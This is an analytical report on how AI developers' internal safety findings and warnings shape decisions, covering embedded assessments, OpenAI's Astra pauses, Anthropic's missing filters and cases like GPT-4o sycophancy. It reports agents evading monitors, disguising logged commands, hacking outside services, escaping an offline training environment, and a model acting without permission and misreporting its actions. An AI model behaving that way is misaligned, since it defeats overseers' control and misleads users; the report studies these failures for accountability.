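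| Company | Reporting to senior management and the board | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 0% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |

Naver, a South Korean technology company, lets its board or risk management committee make the final decision on risks, but says almost nothing about what information they receive. OpenAI describes its reports and its committee in detail, but its framework does not mention anyone who would check the reports for the board. Microsoft scored highest for internal audit, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's general audit procedures. The researchers could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed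 the rules.

These scores measure published text, not practice, so a company that broke detailed promises could still score well. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share test results. The scores also depend on judgement. OpenAI earned its 75% for reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is neither senior management nor the board, so a stricter scorer might have given it less. The study also discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

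Some of the scores are also out of date. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which the company has since rewritten. The study still helps identify promises that companies have not made. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, so even if they have it, outsiders could not hold them to it.

### Assessors who work inside the company

An embedded assessor is an independent evaluator who works inside an AI developer with access similar to an employee's. Most outside evaluators test a model through the same kind of access that customers have, so they learn little about how the company monitors its own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first two attempts at embedded assessment.

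In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. METR found that Anthropic monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. An agent could remove that label and escape monitoring by changing a single setting. Anthropic did not monitor helper agents started by other agents, and simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors even when the monitors had been given a warning. METR said the labelling flaw would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. A board told only that the company monitored its agents would not have known about these gaps.

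METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then worked at OpenAI in July and August to investigate how its models had hacked Hugging Face. They had planned two days on site but needed six. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help. In about 7% of the transcripts, they found signs that agents had disguised their actions so that the recorded commands did not match what they had done. OpenAI's own logs were therefore not always reliable.

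Both assessments had large gaps. The METR employee at Anthropic examined only part of the monitoring and apparently did not check whether staff responded to alarms in time. At OpenAI, the assessors could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and the assessors had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. The assessors could establish a good deal about what had happened, but they could not confirm that they had seen everything.

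In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team permanently. He promised its members desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Under his proposal, the company could remove secrets and legally protected material from the team's reports, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. OpenAI first set detailed terms in November, in agreements with four organisations, and critics thought they fell short of Altman's promise.

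Companies understandably worry that assessors with such access may overhear commercial secrets, and that a court may order them to hand over what they have learned. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, limits on what assessors can take away, and a waiting period before they may work for a competitor. They argue that some legal and reputational risk is unavoidable, because an assessor who could never embarrass the company would provide little reassurance.

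Embedded assessors and internal auditors would do somewhat different jobs. Assessors can publish and have no career in the company to protect, but the company chooses them and agrees on terms with them. Internal auditors can see confidential business decisions and follow up for years, but the public will rarely read their reports. If an assessor found a gap in the monitoring and the company fixed it, an internal auditor could check six months later that the fix was still in place. Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond voluntary agreements by requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law.

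Assessors' findings help directors only if directors receive them. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors first report to a senior employee responsible for safety, and take serious or unresolved problems to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trust. In extreme cases they would go to the government. METR's public report on its work at Anthropic describes no such formal route. METR did not need one when it found a fault that left helper agents unmonitored, because Anthropic fixed the fault within 24 hours.

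## When has an internal finding changed a decision?

METR's finding clearly led Anthropic to repair its monitoring. The cause of a decision is usually harder to identify. A safety team may report a problem and the company may delay a model a week later, but a lawsuit or a shortage of computing power that same week could also explain the delay.

An internal finding deserves credit for a decision if it meets four conditions:

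- The finding came before the decision.
- The people who made the decision had received it.
- The decision departed from the existing plan.
- No other cause explains the change as well.

Suppose the doctor on the health chatbot team writes a memo on Monday about the chatbot's bad advice on chest pain, and on Thursday the executives postpone next week's launch by a month. The memo did not cause the delay if the product manager never passed it on. If the executives did see the memo, but the payment system also broke down on Wednesday, the memo deserves less credit for the delay.

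The last condition is a matter of degree. If 80 of 100 companies in this position postpone the launch, and 40 of those would have done so without the memo, the memo caused half of the postponements. An outsider who sees one of these companies postpone should give the memo about a 50% chance of being the reason. Outsiders seldom know such numbers, but they can look for details that only one cause would explain. For example, the broken payment system would not explain why the executives used the extra month to add a handover to a nurse for chest pain.

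### Claude Opus 4

Before its release in May 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did better than earlier models in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the stronger safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it could no longer rule this out. It therefore released Opus 4 with tighter security against theft and with classifiers, which are programs that check conversations and block help with such weapons.

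Sonnet 4 came out on the same day without these safeguards. This suggests that the test results mattered, because a general wish to look careful would have applied to both models. However, Anthropic had been preparing the safeguards for months, and it said that adopting them early made the release simpler. The finding probably determined when Anthropic introduced the safeguards and which model got them first, but the company would presumably have introduced them eventually. Acting on the finding caused only modest disruption, since the release went ahead.

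### Astra's cyber capabilities

OpenAI faced a similar uncertainty in August 2026 about its unreleased model Astra. It had tested the model over a few days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its *Preparedness Framework*. This assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet given Astra the rating, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*.

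OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

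Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a much larger slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown only partly to the evidence about Astra. It also cited the July incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, and in another post it linked the training pause to that incident alone.

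The dates also make it less likely that the Astra assessment caused the two-week pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If it was already over, it must have begun by 4 August, three days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. In that case, the assessment does not meet the first condition for this part of the slowdown, though it may have helped keep the largest run on hold.

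The Astra assessment is a much better explanation for other changes. OpenAI's new monitoring rules covered training and tests with tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. After 7 August, the company added a rule for Astra alone, requiring monitoring whenever anyone used the model with tools. It also applied its strictest security level to all work on Astra, though by 18 August engineers had still not moved a significant number of tasks to environments that met that level. Astra had played no part in the hacking of Hugging Face, so that incident doesn't explain why OpenAI singled out the model.

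These measures were expensive. OpenAI wrote that its stricter security in general had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would also cover the cost of the extra computing for monitoring rather than charge customers for it. But OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stated that the slowdown was not a pause on all research, training or customer products.

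Politics may have influenced the company too. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about its plans, and lawmakers were calling for new controls on AI. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu, a member of the US Congress, discussed OpenAI's announcement alongside a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Political pressure could explain why OpenAI publicized its caution, but it is a poor explanation for a monitoring rule about one model. Some people online suspected that the slowdown was an excuse for disappointing finances, but the disappointing results were for the second quarter, which ended before the slowdown began.

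In September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and began to release Astra, 27 days after its first announcement. It started with a limited set of organisations, and the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot tell how much later than intended this was, because the timing was unclear even before the slowdown. The restrictions are stronger evidence that the assessment mattered, because they apply to the capability that had worried the testers.

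### The September alert

Monitoring software detected that a research model in training at OpenAI had reached an outside service on the internet on 20 September, although its training environment should have been offline. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* report the following times from OpenAI.

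| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 September | The model reached the outside service |
| Within 15 minutes | The monitoring software raised an alert |
| 3 minutes later | A person began to review the alert |
| About two and a half hours later | OpenAI stopped the training run |
| By 25 September | OpenAI decided on a wider pause and published a report |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumed training |

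The alert reached a person quickly, but stopping the run took much longer. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. If this alert had top priority, the run should have stopped about 45 minutes after the model reached the service, but it continued for roughly two hours past that point. According to Exame, an automatic stop that staff expected did not happen, which caused confusion. Some staff may have believed the software had already dealt with the problem.

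OpenAI had also received earlier warnings without recognising them. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company's investigation found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. The monitoring software had not given all of these cases the severity OpenAI expected. OpenAI had also misread some of the alerts, concluding that an agent had not reached an outside service because it had not found the information it was looking for.

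After stopping the run, OpenAI decided to pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's explanation, which began, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The alert showed that this assumption was false. Other runs presumably depended on it too, so there was a reason to stop them as well. Without the written safety case, staff might have treated the incident as a fault in one training run and repaired it.

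IT之家 and the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* both say the halt in training and evaluation lasted 11 days. The Tribune's figure is based on OpenAI's October account. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, the date of the incident, but OpenAI wrote that it had decided on the wider pause "subsequently". The halt may therefore have been a few days shorter for models other than the one involved.

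OpenAI lost up to 11 days of work on its most capable models and abandoned training the model involved. During that time, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and researchers gave them code and hints. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

OpenAI judged for itself that the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) mentions a separate pilot review earlier in the year, in which METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

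The alert almost certainly caused OpenAI to stop the affected run, since the company acted within hours and before the public knew anything. Its role in the wider pause is slightly less certain. Sam Altman had publicly supported slower AI development about a week earlier, and OpenAI was telling dozens of organisations that its agents had got around security controls or otherwise affected their systems, so executives may have been readier than usual to stop everything. But these pressures don't explain why the pause came just after the alert, or why OpenAI ended it after testing and repairing the environments.

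### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the halt, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of Astra that it had planned to offer in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The New York Times also reported that the model had not met the company's safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

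OpenAI's internal tests had found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its actions. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not name.

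GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved on earlier versions by giving up less often when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorized actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight, and the airline's site rejects the payment card. A model that gives up easily will report the failure, while a very persistent one may try another card it finds in the user's files. The second model would score higher in a launch review that counted only completed bookings.

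This case meets the first three conditions. OpenAI had tested the model before it decided, and whoever made the decision must have known the results, because Jain explained it by comparing them with the company's standard for release. The company also gave up a planned launch at a bad time commercially. Its annual developer conference was a day away, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the day the Journal's report appeared. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so it did not lose its whole investment.

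OpenAI may have had other reasons for the decision. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI in June, was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A US Senate subcommittee was also due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents later that week. A company under this scrutiny has good reason not to release a model that deceives its users, and perhaps some reason not to release any new model.

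The halt in training is another rival explanation, because OpenAI could not easily have finished preparing a model for October while it had stopped testing its most capable models. But the halt ended on 1 October, and a loss of 11 days would normally cause only a short delay. On 18 November, seven weeks later, OpenAI still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back until it met the company's safety standards.

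The test results therefore look like the main cause, although the political pressure may have made OpenAI less willing to grant an exception. Jain admitted that the new model was worse than the old one in some respects, which is awkward for a company to say about its own product. If OpenAI had wanted only to calm the politicians, it could have announced a delay for "additional testing" without admitting this.

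Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called taking more time a good decision in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She also said that developers were in a race, and questioned whether the public could trust them to weigh risks properly with a competitor close behind. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI accepted a delay while a competitor launched a product. But OpenAI already had a capable model on sale, so waiting was easier than for a company with nothing to sell.

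### Anthropic's missing filters

The classifiers that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 should have covered the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers to help train them, but they did not run there until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and about 133 million exchanges took place on them, as The Next Web reported from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

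Most of these contractors could hold open conversations instead of choosing between fixed answers. Outside firms had vetted them, and many of those firms had no screening that could have stopped someone who wanted to make even a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have found work at one of the firms.

A software setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging, so the staff who would have reviewed suspicious conversations received no record of them. Anthropic could find out what people had asked only by going back to the original transcripts.

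Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which people tried to get harmful answers. The remaining 62, or about one for every two million exchanges, had neither explanation.

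The small number is reassuring, but it depends on how well the model recognised harmful requests. Someone with bad intentions might have spread a question over several conversations or presented it as ordinary chemistry. A later review also can't take back an answer a contractor has already read.

Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade" of the company's safety record, and notes that the new rating was no higher than "low". The filters now also cover the contractor platforms.

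These changes seem to be due almost entirely to the internal finding, because outsiders did not know about the gap. But the decision was also the easiest in this group. Anthropic already had the filters and only had to run them on more traffic, while OpenAI had to give up a product launch. A company that reliably fixes problems this easy may still ignore ones that require a larger sacrifice.

### Why the February report missed the gap

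The gap was already about nine months old when Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report. The report had sections on the company's levels of protection and its monitoring. Anthropic had also asked its own staff to criticise the draft and had published a list of the safeguards its models were meant to have. None of this revealed that one of the main safeguards was off for millions of conversations.

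The missing logs are probably a large part of the reason. A filter that is off produces no alarms, just like a working filter that finds nothing. Anyone who checked the records would have found no signs of trouble from the contractor platforms and might have concluded that the contractors were behaving well.

The people reviewing the draft may also have had little chance of noticing the problem. A description of how the filters work can be accurate even if the filters do not run everywhere, so a careful reader would find no mistake. The reviewer would have needed to ask which routes to the model existed and whether anyone had tested each one. An engineer who worked on the contractor platforms could have answered, but may never have read the draft. METR's outside review did not fill this gap because it examined the section on automated research.

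Anthropic could have tested the filter directly, with little effort, by sending a few harmless messages designed to trigger it through each platform. An internal auditor could run this test. Suppose that a working filter blocks 95% of such messages and that its mistakes are independent. The chance of it missing three in a row is then about 1 in 8,000, so three unblocked messages in a row would have been enough to show that something was wrong.

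### Which cases become public

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both can choose which successes to disclose. This could make internal reporting look far more effective than it is. Suppose 100 serious warnings reach a company's executives in a year, and 20 change a decision. If the company announces 10 of these successes and journalists discover 5 of the 80 failures, the public sees 15 cases. Two thirds of those are successes, although only 20 of the 100 warnings changed a decision.

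According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring. OpenAI officials had known about it but decided not to disclose it. The company replied that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

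On 16 September, OpenAI began to publish regular reports on misbehaviour by its models, starting with six cases. Some were embarrassing, including one in which an unreleased model told an agent to hide its cheating. OpenAI warned that the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. They also cover what models did, so they might not mention an executive who dismissed a warning.

The outside assessors who started work at OpenAI in November could learn about some of the missing cases. Apollo Research will have a team of six there for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm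 something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An assessor would probably hear about an overruled warning in conversation, so the confirmation rule could keep important details out of the published reports.

The public record can also make internal reporting look less effective than it is, because a risk that someone fixes early leaves little trace. If an engineer on the health chatbot team notices the advice about chest pain in the first week and corrects it that afternoon, the launch goes ahead on schedule and no committee meets. If the engineer notices it the day before launch, the result would be a delay, several memos and perhaps a newspaper article. A company that finds its problems early may therefore have fewer delays to report than a careless one.

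OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an early case in which an internal finding changed a decision. A small number of staff were using a model designed to work on tasks for a long time, and they saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to develop new tests. Because the model was in limited internal use, outsiders would probably never have heard about the pause if OpenAI had not written about it.

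Companies could make early successes easier to count by writing down their plan before each safety review, including the release date, the intended users and the safeguards. Anyone with access could later compare the plan with what happened. The record would still leave out a fix that an engineer made in the first week, unless the engineer noted it.

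## When have internal warnings failed to change a decision?

Employees at Meta and OpenAI have warned against decisions that their companies then went ahead with. Journalists and plaintiffs have uncovered enough about five of these warnings to show roughly who raised them, who made the decisions and why the warnings failed.

A warning can fail at different points. If the doctor on the health chatbot team objects to the chatbot's advice on chest pain, the product manager may never pass the objection on. The executives may hear it but give more weight to the good ratings from test users. They may answer that the chatbot meets its release criterion, so no rule prevents the launch. Or they may not dispute the objection but launch anyway because they have announced a date. Each failure needs its own remedy. For example, a second reporting route helps when a manager doesn't pass on an objection,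 but not when executives are unwilling to move a launch date.

People who judge these decisions today know how they turned out, and people tend to believe after an event that it was easier to predict than it was, which is called hindsight bias. It is fairer to judge the decisions by what the decision-makers knew, what reasons they gave, and how many similar warnings turned out to be unfounded. The number of unfounded warnings is nearly always missing, because reporters have little reason to investigate a warning that came to nothing.

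### Facebook's ranking change

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), announced that the program choosing which posts people see first would favour posts that led them to interact with friends and family. He presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on the site. According to internal memos, the company had a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described these memos in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, which is now in the records of the US House of Representatives.

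Facebook measured interaction in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Before multipliers, a post with 200 likes and 2 significant comments would score 260, while a post with 20 likes and 20 significant comments would score 620, even if the commenters were quarrelling.

Staff noticed the side effects within months. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that divisive posts were spreading best. A team of data scientists cited his email in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party believed the change had led it to make 80% of its posts negative, up from half.

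This came too late to affect the original decision, but it could have changed the decision to keep the formula. Data scientists identified one part of the program as a particular problem. That part promoted posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share again. In early tests on civic and health posts, weakening it reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

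Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. According to her memo of April 2020, he was open to a test but would not launch "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, which the points measured. The warning had reached the top of the company along with a remedy, but Zuckerberg would extend the remedy only if it did little to reduce engagement.

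Pressure on Facebook may have made it less likely to act on internal warnings. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) quotes Eli Pariser, who had talked to Facebook officials about polarisation. He remembered a period of sincere self-examination at the company after 2016, which began to change in March 2018 with the Cambridge Analytica scandal over users' data.

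Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some of them had been growing for decades. According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson also said that engagement with friends and family was better for people than the alternative. In August 2021, 16 months after Stepanov's meeting, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts.

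Some of the evidence against the 2018 change is weaker than it looks. Peretti's business depended on traffic from Facebook, and a political party that has become more hostile may have a motive to blame the formula. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but those months followed violent clashes over Catalan independence. Nobody has shown how much the formula added to political hostility, so Facebook's reply is fair but limited.

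But by April 2020, Zuckerberg had more than complaints to go on, because his staff had tried the remedy on two kinds of post and it had reduced false content. He could see, without predicting anything about democracy, that extending it to other posts could reduce false content there too, with some loss of engagement. His answer was a judgement about how much engagement to give up for that reduction, and it would be open to the same criticism if no scandal had followed.

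### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

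Before the launch, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried out the update and said it felt off. It was too likely to prolong a conversation and praise the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

Nearly all the other evidence favoured a launch. The standard tests looked good, and OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing them with the rest. Users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return each day.

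OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had to decide whether to hold back an update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the test users had liked it. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," OpenAI wrote, without naming the people who made the decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the launch review. The people deciding would then have heard that the model felt "slightly off", when the testers could have told them the most useful part of the warning,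 that it flattered people.

The user test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and believes this helped to weaken the reward signal that had limited flattery. Asking other users whether they liked the result was bound to favour a model trained to please users. An average rating can also hide rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be seven people in a test of 10,000, too few to change the average much.

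OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's only evidence against its figures was therefore the testers' impressions.

Testers have presumably had similar doubts about many models that turned out fine. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, says that models often feel odd during development and that it can be very hard to work out why. It estimates that a company like OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and it says that relying on a feeling is risky.

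A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. Suppose testers review 50 updates, 5 of them bad, and object to 4 of the bad ones and 9 of the 45 good ones. Their objections are wrong in 9 cases out of 13, but an objection still raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to 31%. If a bad launch does ten times as much damage as a delay, launching despite an objection does about three times as much damage, on average, as waiting.

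OpenAI's mistake was understandable given the evidence it had. It described the choice as launching the update or withholding it, but a delay of a few days might have let the testers identify what was bothering them. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good.

Withdrawing the update only partly solved the problem, because OpenAI went back to a late-March version that Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn version was available for less than a week, so it probably explains few of these cases.

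GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It flattered users less, and a team that included Stanford psychiatrists judged it better at recognising mental health problems. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Anyone who objected to the next popular update would therefore face much the same pressure that the testers faced in April.

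### Meta's rules for chatbots

An internal Meta document permitted the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Reuters revealed this in August 2025, in a report that Global News published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the chatbots. It also allowed the chatbots to write an argument that black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

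The people responsible for catching harmful conduct had approved it in writing. An employee who saw a chatbot flirt with a child and checked the rules would have found no violation.

Some employees had objected to the underlying product more than a year earlier. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes their messages, which New Mexico obtained in a child safety lawsuit. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the chatbots and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash".

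The messages suggest that Zuckerberg made the main decisions, but the evidence is second-hand because the documents in the filing include nothing he wrote. According to one employee in February 2024, he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. A summary of a meeting that month records that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress choice and non-censorship. In March, another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a parental control that could turn the chatbots off. The managers of generative AI had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

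He therefore seems to have accepted part of the warning. But a ban on explicit conversations does not cover romantic ones that are not explicit, and the written rules allowed those.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently, and said it had not revised some other passages Reuters had pointed out. He later accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking" messages and said that even these showed Zuckerberg setting limits. A simple error is hard to believe when so many departments had approved the text, though a lawyer who reviews 200 pages may read closely only the parts about the law.

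Meta made changes after the publicity. US Senator Hawley demanded the company's records and complained that it had retracted the rules only after they became public (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). Meta then said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic exchanges with minors and conversations about self-harm (G4Media, *Meta limitează chatboturile AI pentru adolescenţi*). In January 2026, a week before a trial over harm to children, it announced that teenagers would temporarily lose access to its AI characters (AP, *Meta temporarily blocks teen access to AI characters ahead of LA trial*, 2026).

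Meta announced in April that parents would be able to see what their children discussed with its AI, about two years after staff had pushed for parental controls. Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) adds that the company had lost the New Mexico case the month before and had to pay $375 million. Both that case and a larger settlement in August concerned the safety of children on Meta's platforms in general. In the settlement, Meta agreed to pay a group of states up to $17 billion and accept an independent auditor, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

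Judging this case takes little hindsight. Nobody needed a forecast to object to romantic conversations with children, because the conduct was already described in writing, and Clegg's email shows that at least one senior person predicted the reaction correctly. Zuckerberg's appeal to choice is a serious argument about what adults may do with a chatbot, but a poor one about children. Outsiders can't tell how many of the safety staff's other objections were exaggerated, because New Mexico chose which messages to file.

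### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account whose user had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees examined the messages. Some saw a possible threat and wanted to tell the Canadian police, while others doubted the messages met the standard for contacting them. Company leaders decided not to report the user. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* gives this account, based on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

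OpenAI banned the account. According to the police, its user killed eight people on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims were the attacker's mother and stepbrother, a teaching assistant and five schoolchildren.

OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral to the police. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company's rule required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that OpenAI had found no credible or imminent planning. The company also said it had to weigh the possibility of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unjustified police visit can cause. It contacted the police after the attack.

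On this account, the warning reached the leaders but failed because the rule allowed them to stay silent. The attack came about eight months after the review, which is hardly "imminent" in the usual sense. Someone who planned slowly might never have met the standard, however alarming their messages were.

Plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in 2026 instead blame the company's concern for its image. They claim that its global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. If the plaintiffs are right, a better rule might not have helped, because the people applying it had other priorities. Records of the June 2025 discussion could show which account is true.

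British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, although Altman had publicly apologised (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). In November, Follman's *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026) quoted the chatbot as telling the attacker to "be clever about it". If the reviewers saw replies like this in June 2025, they had a fault in the product to report as well as a worrying user, and banning one account would not have fixed that fault for anyone else.

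Hindsight is most misleading in this case. Many people write violent stories, vent their anger or test what a chatbot will say, and very few of them attack anyone. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 such accounts a year, and 2 of the users will later commit an attack. Even if the reviewers narrowed the list to 500 accounts that included both attackers, 498 referrals would concern people who were never going to hurt anyone. Some of them would be teenagers or mentally ill, and a visit from armed police could do them real harm.

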